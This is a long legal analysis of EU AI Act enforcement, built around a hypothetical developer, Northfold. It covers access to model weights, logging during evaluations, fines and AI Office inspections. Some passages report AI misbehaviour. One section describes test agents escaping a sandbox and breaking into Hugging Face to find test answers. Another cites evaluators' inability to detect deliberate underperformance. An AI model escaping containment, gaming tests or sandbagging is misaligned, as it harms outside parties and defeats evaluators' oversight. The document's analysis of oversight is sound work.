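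A better argument for Northfold is that when legislators wanted someone to see a model's parameters, they said so and imposed strict conditions. Annex VII of the Act, which describes how independent bodies check some high-risk AI systems, expressly lets them see a trained model's "parameters", but only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. Article 74 similarly restricts officials' access to the source code of high-risk systems. The Commission could answer that models with systemic risk are more dangerous than, for example, software that ranks job applicants, and that access limited to code would defeat the purpose of evaluating them.

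The Commission would probably win a dispute over access to the model's weights, but its case for access to infrastructure is weaker. A login to the server that runs the model is a "technical means" of reaching it, but the same server may hold other customers' data or Northfold's next model. An order for every system an employee can open would be hard to justify as access to one model. Northfold could challenge an access decision in the General Court on these grounds.

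### Evaluations without logs

Uuk supported the power to have logging disabled, because a company that monitored the Commission's tests could adapt its model to them. CCIA Europe replied that companies need logs to detect attacks, and that Article 55 obliges them to protect models with systemic risk. The Code of Practice also calls on companies to monitor access to stored weights.

Both are right, but about different logs. Northfold could use a log of questions and answers to prepare for the next test. A log of who connected, from where, and how much data left the server would help Northfold notice a thief using a stolen Commission password, without revealing the questions. The regulation allows the Commission to disable logging only as far as the "integrity and confidentiality" of the evaluation requires. Northfold could therefore argue for turning off the question-and-answer log and keeping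 most of the connection log.

Volume alone would reveal a great deal. Suppose officials collected 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, at about four bytes per token:

10,000 × 1,000 × 4 bytes = 40 megabytes.

The weights take up 2 terabytes, 50,000 times as much data as the test would transfer. A meter on the network connection could cut off the transfer long before anyone had copied the weights, without recording the test's contents. Officials studying the model's internal state would need to move much more data, so the two sides would have to agree on a higher limit beforehand or store the results on the isolated server.

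If the Commission insisted on disabling every log, the evaluation would weaken Northfold's security. An independent technician could keep the security logs during the test and open them only if something went wrong. CCIA Europe suggested a controlled evaluation environment, which would achieve much the same. The final text allows either, because it lets the Commission disable logging but doesn't require it to.

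Disabling logs doesn't help if the model can detect that it is being tested. Uuk cites an April 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, an independent evaluator. METR warned that it could not reliably tell with its method whether o3 was deliberately underperforming, and that it had only limited information about the model. This is a reason to give evaluators deeper access than an ordinary API provides, including access to the model's written reasoning, but it doesn't show that they need to take the weights away.

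### Secrets in the Commission's file

Article 78 requires the Commission and anyone working for it to protect trade secrets, including source code, maintain adequate cybersecurity, and delete data they no longer need. The implementing regulation extends the security and deletion duties to outside experts. Neither text requires anything as specific as disconnected servers, so the Commission's copy of the weights might have less precise protection than the developer's original.

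If the Commission moves towards a fine, Article 8 entitles the accused company to redacted versions of the documents mentioned in the Commission's preliminary findings. It also lets a few named outside lawyers and technical experts see almost the whole file without redactions, sometimes only at the Commission's offices, but they may not show the documents to the company that hired them.

This arrangement creates a risk for companies that are not under investigation. If the Commission were investigating a competitor and had collected Northfold's evaluation data for comparison, the competitor's outside experts could read that data in full. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission may withhold a document if disclosure would do more harm than it would help the defence, and a weights file would be an obvious candidate.

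The Commission would also have reason to keep its test questions secret from Northfold, since it could not reuse them once the company knew them. But if Northfold failed a test, it would need to see the questions to contest the result. Showing them only to Northfold's outside experts would be a sensible compromise.

Under Article 9, the Commission must tell the "originators" of information that others may gain access to it. This could help the outside experts who wrote the test questions stored in Frankfurt, whom the American rules mostly ignore. If the Commission decides to disclose something despite a claim of confidentiality, however, they have only one week to object. After an objection, the Commission can set a disclosure date as little as one week later. Article 9 applies only to information obtained for formal proceedings. Before then, the experts have only the general protection of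 Article 78.

### Fines and the right to be heard

Under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model. In every case the limit is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. (Christoph puts the limit for refusals at 1%, but Mondaq's account matches Article 101.) The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

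If Northfold had a turnover of €2 billion, it could be fined up to €60 million for refusing. Uuk pointed out that Article 101 mentions periodic penalties, which grow for as long as a company disobeys, but doesn't set out when the Commission may impose them or how large they may be. The final implementing regulation didn't settle either point. Competition law, by contrast, sets a penalty for every day of delay. A company with something very damaging to hide might prefer a single fine to an evaluation.

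The Commission can make a stronger threat under Article 93, which lets it restrict a model's sale in the Union or have the model withdrawn. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. CCIA Europe argued that the AI Act allows such interim measures only against AI systems, and the courts may eventually have to decide whether it is right.

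Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks. Authorities must state the exact grounds for a decision and explain how to challenge it. Except in urgent cases, they must also give the company at least ten working days to comment before they decide. The law covers any "measure, decision or order", so Northfold could claim the right to comment before the Commission adopted an access decision. The Commission might reply that an access decision is only a step in an investigation.

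A company can comment to the Commission, but this doesn't give it precompliance review by a neutral judge. AI & Partners complained that the draft gave companies no way to contest the terms of access before complying, and the final text doesn't add one. As with a competition request, Northfold would have to ask the General Court for an urgent suspension. It would have a good case against sending a copy of the weights, but a much weaker one against supervised tests on its own server.

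### The escaped agents of summer 2026

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the test environment, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to look for the test answers. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems.

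These incidents show why full logs matter more than scores. A model that gains unauthorized access to a test's answers may get an excellent score, and an authority that saw only the score would have no reason to worry. Anthropic was able to search for similar cases because it had kept detailed test records.

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported incidents to the AI Office, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had sometimes learned of incidents from the press. The Commission sent both companies more questions on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which affected Europe, which models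 had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that it also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports a Commission official's view that the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. Article 55 gives this view some support, since it requires developers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. It would also matter whether the companies had already released the models they were testing.

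Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. No access order under Article 92 seems to have become public.

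The Commission could issue one without waiting for formal proceedings. Uuk summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups urged the Commission to move on to evaluations and develop the ability to check companies' claims about compute and test results. Staffing may be the main constraint. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, fewer than a third of the office's staff work on AI safety. Christoph cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

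Officials need the transcripts and network logs more than they need the models to find out what happened in July. Testing a model again could show whether it would try to escape again, but not what it did inside Hugging Face. The Commission can demand those records under Article 91, but it would have to rely on OpenAI's staff to find them.

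## The European Union's power to inspect AI companies' premises, July 2026

European officials can look for an AI company's records themselves when investigating an AI system, such as Northfold's assistant, but not when investigating the general-purpose model it runs on. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, created this power by adding Article 75a to the AI Act. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, although Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission proposed centralised oversight of AI systems by AI Office*, a timeline of the changes, dates the AI Office's new powers from 2 August. The office had apparently announced no inspections by early December.

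### The systems the AI Office supervises

The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Article 75, which makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of any system developed by the same company, or the same corporate group, as the general-purpose model it runs on. A developer therefore can't avoid this supervision by moving its chatbot into a subsidiary. The office also supervises every system that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever made the model.

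The AI Office supervises Northfold's assistant because Northfold made both the assistant and the model. If an unrelated start-up built a tutoring app on Northfold's model, a national authority would supervise the app. The AI Office supervises the chatbot Grok within X because X is a very large platform, and it supervises the separate Grok app because xAI makes both the app and the model.

National authorities still supervise some AI systems even when one company made both the system and its underlying model. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, lists among these systems in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, and systems used in the administration of justice or by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The regulation also excepts systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as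 power grids.

A national authority that suspects that Northfold's assistant does not comply with the Act can ask the AI Office to examine it. The office has up to four months to reply, so evidence in a chat log that Northfold erases after 30 days could be gone by then.

The office currently has few rules to enforce against chatbots. The detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, start in December 2027 at the earliest. But the Act's bans on certain practices already apply, and since 2 December 2026 they have covered systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

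### From the November 2025 proposal to the final text

The European Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 gave the AI Office all the powers of a *market surveillance authority*, the kind of national body that checks whether toys and machines are safe. Those powers come from Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks, and include inspections, though the proposal itself had no inspection clause. The Commission wanted to define the details itself later, in an implementing act.

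Governments preferred to settle the details in the AI Act. The Council of the European Union's *Second Presidency compromise text*, dated 12 February 2026, contained separate articles on investigations, requests and inspections, commitments, and fines. In an explanatory note, the Council traced the wording to the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the law on product checks. Agence Europe, in *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers of Artificial Intelligence Office*, compared the inspection powers to those in competition law. It also noted that governments had made opening an investigation optional, whereas the first compromise had required it on reasonable suspicion.

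Several governments raised doubts in the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). Austria wanted to delete the list of inspection powers, because product inspectors already had such powers and a new list might narrow them. Germany wondered whether the Act needed so much detail. Ireland asked how its authorities could stay independent if the AI Office could ask them to investigate on its behalf. Czechia pointed out that the text was unclear on whether officials could enter private homes.

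Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. The Parliament approved the regulation on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The final text kept the list that Austria disliked and added a power to seal premises and records. It dropped the February draft's words "announced or unannounced", but surprise visits remain possible because it refers to the product-check power, which expressly covers unannounced inspections.

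### Requests and orders

The AI Office can use its powers before it formally opens an investigation. To open one, it needs reasonable grounds to suspect that a company has broken the Act.

| Power | Main conditions | Maximum cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request for information | States the legal basis, purpose and deadline | Nothing, but a misleading answer can cost €7.5 million or 1% of turnover |
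| Binding decision requiring information | As above, and mentions the right to go to court | €15 million or 3% of turnover, plus daily penalties |
| Retention order | Covers data and documents the office considers necessary | €15 million or 3% |
| Order for access and explanations | None specific to this order | €15 million or 3% |
| Remote inspection | Must be necessary; the office first informs the national authority | €15 million or 3%, plus daily penalties |
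| On-site inspection | As for a remote inspection, plus a judge's permission where national law requires it | As for a remote inspection; police may help officials enter |

For a large company, the limit is the higher of the two figures. Daily penalties can reach 5% of average daily turnover. If Northfold had a turnover of €2 billion and refused to let inspectors in, it could owe

€2,000,000,000 ÷ 365 × 0.05 ≈ €274,000 a day,

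on top of a fine of up to €60 million. This is a clearer threat than the one behind an order for access to a model, for which the legislators left the daily penalty undefined. The AI Office can also make a company that has broken the rules pay the full cost of investigating it, including staff and equipment.

A retention order fills a gap in the model rules, which don't let the Commission order a company to preserve anything. The order covers "data" as well as documents, so it could require Northfold to keep old versions of its assistant's weights, and investigators could then rerun the exact version that had misbehaved. If Northfold updated the model every week and each version took up two terabytes, it would have 26 versions totaling 52 terabytes after six months. Storing them all would then cost only roughly $1,000 a month, at a typical cloud price of about $20 per terabyte a month.

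The access order is also easier to use than its counterpart for models. The AI Office doesn't have to consult the board of member states, or request documents first when it is checking compliance. However, Article 75a has no equivalent of the implementing regulation for models, which lists weights, infrastructure and employee-level access. The article only requires companies to provide access to their systems and explain them.

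### Remote and on-site inspections

During an inspection, officials can examine relevant material on any medium, copy data and other records, seal rooms and records for as long as necessary, and record staff's explanations.

The listed powers apply to remote inspections as well as visits, except those, such as entry, that make sense only at a building. An official in Brussels could log in to one of Northfold's systems, look through the assistant's safety tests and save a copy. Nothing in the article authorises officials to break into a computer, so Northfold would have to provide the login, and they could fine it if it refused.

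The provisions on judges cover only on-site inspections, so in a remote inspection officials may be able to copy data over a network without a judge's permission. This weaker protection seems hard to justify, since the data is the same either way. If officials wanted to search laptops that staff also used privately, Northfold could cite the Court of Justice's July 2026 ruling on prior approval for such devices.

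During an on-site inspection, officials may enter business premises, land or property "located in the Union" that belong to the company under investigation. That mostly answers Czechia's question. An engineer's home is not the company's premises, so the article doesn't let officials enter it, whereas the competition rules do. Officials also can't force their way into an office themselves, but if the company resists, the national authority must help them and can call the police.

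The AI Office can instead ask a national authority to carry out the inspection under national law. Malta wanted to allow this only when the nature or scale of the case justified it, and Sweden wanted authorities to be able to refuse if they were too busy. The final text contains neither condition, but it provides that the national authority "may" act, which suggests the authority can decline.

### What a national judge may ask

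Where national law requires a judge's permission for an on-site inspection, the AI Office must apply for it. The office may apply as a precaution before anyone has resisted. The judge must decide promptly, using the same test as in competition cases.

As in those cases, the judge can ask about the office's suspicions but can't see its file or decide that the inspection is unnecessary. If the office told an Irish judge that users had complained about sexual images, the judge could ask how many complaints there were and whether they concerned Northfold's assistant or someone else's app. But the judge could not insist on reading the complaints and would largely have to trust the office's account of them.

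Officials may use information from an inspection only for the purposes of the AI Act. Recital 32 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the legislators' explanation of the amendments, adds that officials investigating under either the AI Act or the Digital Services Act may use information obtained under the other only if the company agrees. The documents about Grok that the Commission obtained from X under the Digital Services Act would therefore not automatically be available to the AI Office, even though the office is part of the Commission.

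### Source code and the powers of product inspectors

Article 74 of the AI Act has its own rules for examining high-risk systems. Paragraph 12 gives authorities full access to the documentation and to the data used to train and test the system, remotely if necessary. Paragraph 13 gives them access to source code only if they provide reasons, need the code to check whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and have already exhausted tests and checks based on the company's data and documents or found them insufficient.

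Article 75a lets the AI Office use both paragraphs by simple request or binding decision. The article doesn't list them among the inspection powers, and according to recital 33, the office may not use a related general power to get around a specified limit. Officials who lack grounds to request a high-risk system's source code therefore shouldn't be able to copy it during an inspection.

An ordinary chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, so paragraph 13 doesn't protect its code. The AI Office would have to rely on the product-check law, which lets authorities demand technical documents, data and access to "embedded software" needed to assess a product. Northfold could reasonably argue that it would be strange to protect a chatbot's code less than a more dangerous system's. A court might agree and require the office to try testing first, on grounds of proportionality.

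The product-check law also lets authorities buy samples under a false identity and reverse-engineer them. Officials can take a toy apart, but for Northfold's assistant they would mostly open an account under an invented name and test the service that customers get. This would not give them the weights, because Northfold doesn't sell them. If a company published its weights, officials could download them like anyone else.

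The law also lets the AI Office take corrective measures, such as ordering a company to fix a product or taking the product off the market. National product inspectors can have a dangerous product destroyed or made inoperable. If the office used that measure against an assistant, Northfold could comply by switching off the service, without deleting a model it also uses for other products.

### Copying the model beneath a chatbot

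Suppose that in December 2026 users discover that Northfold's assistant will edit photographs of their classmates to make them appear naked. The AI Office inspects Northfold to find out whether the assistant breaks the new ban. An official gains access to the server that holds the model's weights and wants to copy them. Colleagues investigating whether Northfold underestimated the model's systemic risks want to use the copy too.

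The official has a good argument for copying the weights as evidence about the assistant. Competition inspectors may copy only "books and other records", but Article 75a adds "data", which in any ordinary sense includes a file of numbers. The February draft also let officials copy "such" books and data, meaning those relevant to their tasks. The final text omits "such", so the power to copy has no express test of relevance.

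The weights would still be relevant. A company breaks the ban if its system lacks adequate safeguards and the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities" or features make the images a foreseeable and reproducible result. The recitals give refusal training as an example of a safeguard. Refusal training adjusts the weights, so officials may need to study the model to find out whether Northfold trained it properly or only put a filter in front of it.

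Northfold could reply that the legislators put access to systems and copying in separate paragraphs. It could argue that the weights are part of the system, because there would be no assistant without them, and that officials should therefore use them where they are instead of copying them. It could also argue that "data and other records" covers only data that record something, such as a log, but this argument is weaker because the legislators could have kept the narrower wording from competition law.

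Necessity is Northfold's best argument, since the article allows only "necessary" inspections. Officials could test the assistant through an ordinary account or on Northfold's server. If its safeguards failed once in every 200 attempts, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 1,000 attempts would be

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

Inspectors could switch off the server's outer filter and repeat the test to see what the model itself had learned to refuse. They could run both tests without taking away two terabytes of data.

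A copy of the weights would also create a problem if outside experts had helped to obtain it. Article 75a lets the AI Office appoint such experts and requires it to share information from their monitoring work with the relevant national authorities. Spain had asked for the sharing requirement so that governments could benefit from the findings. If the requirement were applied literally to weights, copies of the model would spread across the Union. The duty to protect trade secrets should prevent that, but the possibility is another reason to share only the test results.

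Officials should therefore be able to examine and run the weights during the inspection. They would probably be entitled to copy them only if supervised tests could not answer their questions, for example because Northfold had already swapped models during a test.

It is less clear whether their colleagues could use the copy. The article limits information to "the purpose of this Regulation", meaning the AI Act, which covers both models and systems. The legislators separated information under the AI Act from information under the Digital Services Act, but did not separate information about models from information about systems within the AI Act. An older paragraph of Article 75 even lets national authorities investigating a high-risk system obtain information about its model through the AI Office.

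That older paragraph also helps Northfold, because it allows that a system investigator may be unable to get information about the model directly. Article 75a gives the office inspection powers for its tasks "under this Section", and the rules on models are in a different section with their own procedure. If the Commission could reuse weights from a chatbot inspection, it could sidestep the Article 92 procedure for testing models. The recital against getting around limits doesn't quite cover this, since it concerns the general powers of product inspectors, but the same reasoning applies.

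The courts could reasonably treat documents and weights differently. If an official looking for complaints about images found an email admitting that Northfold had hidden a dangerous test result, the Commission could at least open a second inquiry, as it can in competition cases. The Commission would only be reading an existing document. Running new tests on the weights would produce new evidence about the model, which is what Article 92 regulates, so the Commission should need an Article 92 decision first.

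This would mainly delay the colleagues, because the Commission could adopt that decision within weeks. It would still matter to Northfold because the decision would have to specify the conditions of access, which the company could challenge in court. If the office used the copy without a decision, the EU courts could annul a later fine that relied on the results, but the copy might have been in Brussels for years by then.

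### An inspection of the Dublin office

Northfold's Dublin office is business premises in the Union, so AI Office officials could enter it to investigate the assistant. It isn't clear whether Irish law would require a judge's permission for this new kind of inspection. The AI Office could apply for permission anyway, which would also make it easier to get help from the Irish police if Northfold refused entry.

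The most useful evidence in Dublin would probably be ordinary messages, such as complaints the sales staff had forwarded to Oregon and the engineers' replies. Officials could copy the messages and ask an engineer to explain on the record why the assistant had failed to refuse. They could also ask the assistant questions from the engineer's laptop.

Officials would have a harder time examining files stored in Oregon. The words "located in the Union" describe the premises they may enter, and don't expressly limit the data they may examine once inside. But the product-check law lets authorities demand documents whatever their medium and wherever they are stored, while the inspection list in Article 75a mentions only the medium. Northfold could argue that the legislators left out the place of storage deliberately. The Commission could answer that a file open on a screen in Dublin is effectively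 in Dublin. The *Nuctech* judgment may help the Commission, although the subsidies law in that case refers to information "accessible to" the company, and Article 75a doesn't.

If the Commission is right, officials could copy the scheduler logs that the Dublin engineers can open, but only for certain training runs. The logs of the refusal training would help show whether Northfold had tried to prevent the images. The total number of operations matters for the rules on models but has almost no bearing on the assistant, so officials who wanted to check whether Northfold had left 16,000 chips out of its report would still have to request the logs under Article 91.

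If nobody in Dublin could open the weights file, officials could try to inspect the Oregon server remotely, since the article doesn't specify where the server must be. Northfold would object that the EU was gathering evidence on American territory. An order for access to the assistant, with officials watching tests on Northfold's own server, would be easier to defend.

Northfold's evaluation data is stored within the Union, in Frankfurt, but the building belongs to its cloud provider, which isn't under investigation. The product-check law covers any premises that a company "uses" for its business, and officials might argue that this includes a rented server. Article 75a is narrower, referring to premises "of the operator", and recital 33 should prevent the office from relying on the broader wording. Officials could instead read the test results through a laptop in Dublin or order Northfold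 to hand them over. The outside experts who wrote the questions would have some protection afterwards, because the rules on access to the office's file cover other people's business secrets as well as the company's.

Sealing the Dublin office overnight would not stop an administrator in Oregon from deleting the assistant's old versions. Only a retention order addressed to Northfold would forbid that. Officials would do best to serve the order when they arrive, because sending it earlier would warn the company of the inspection.
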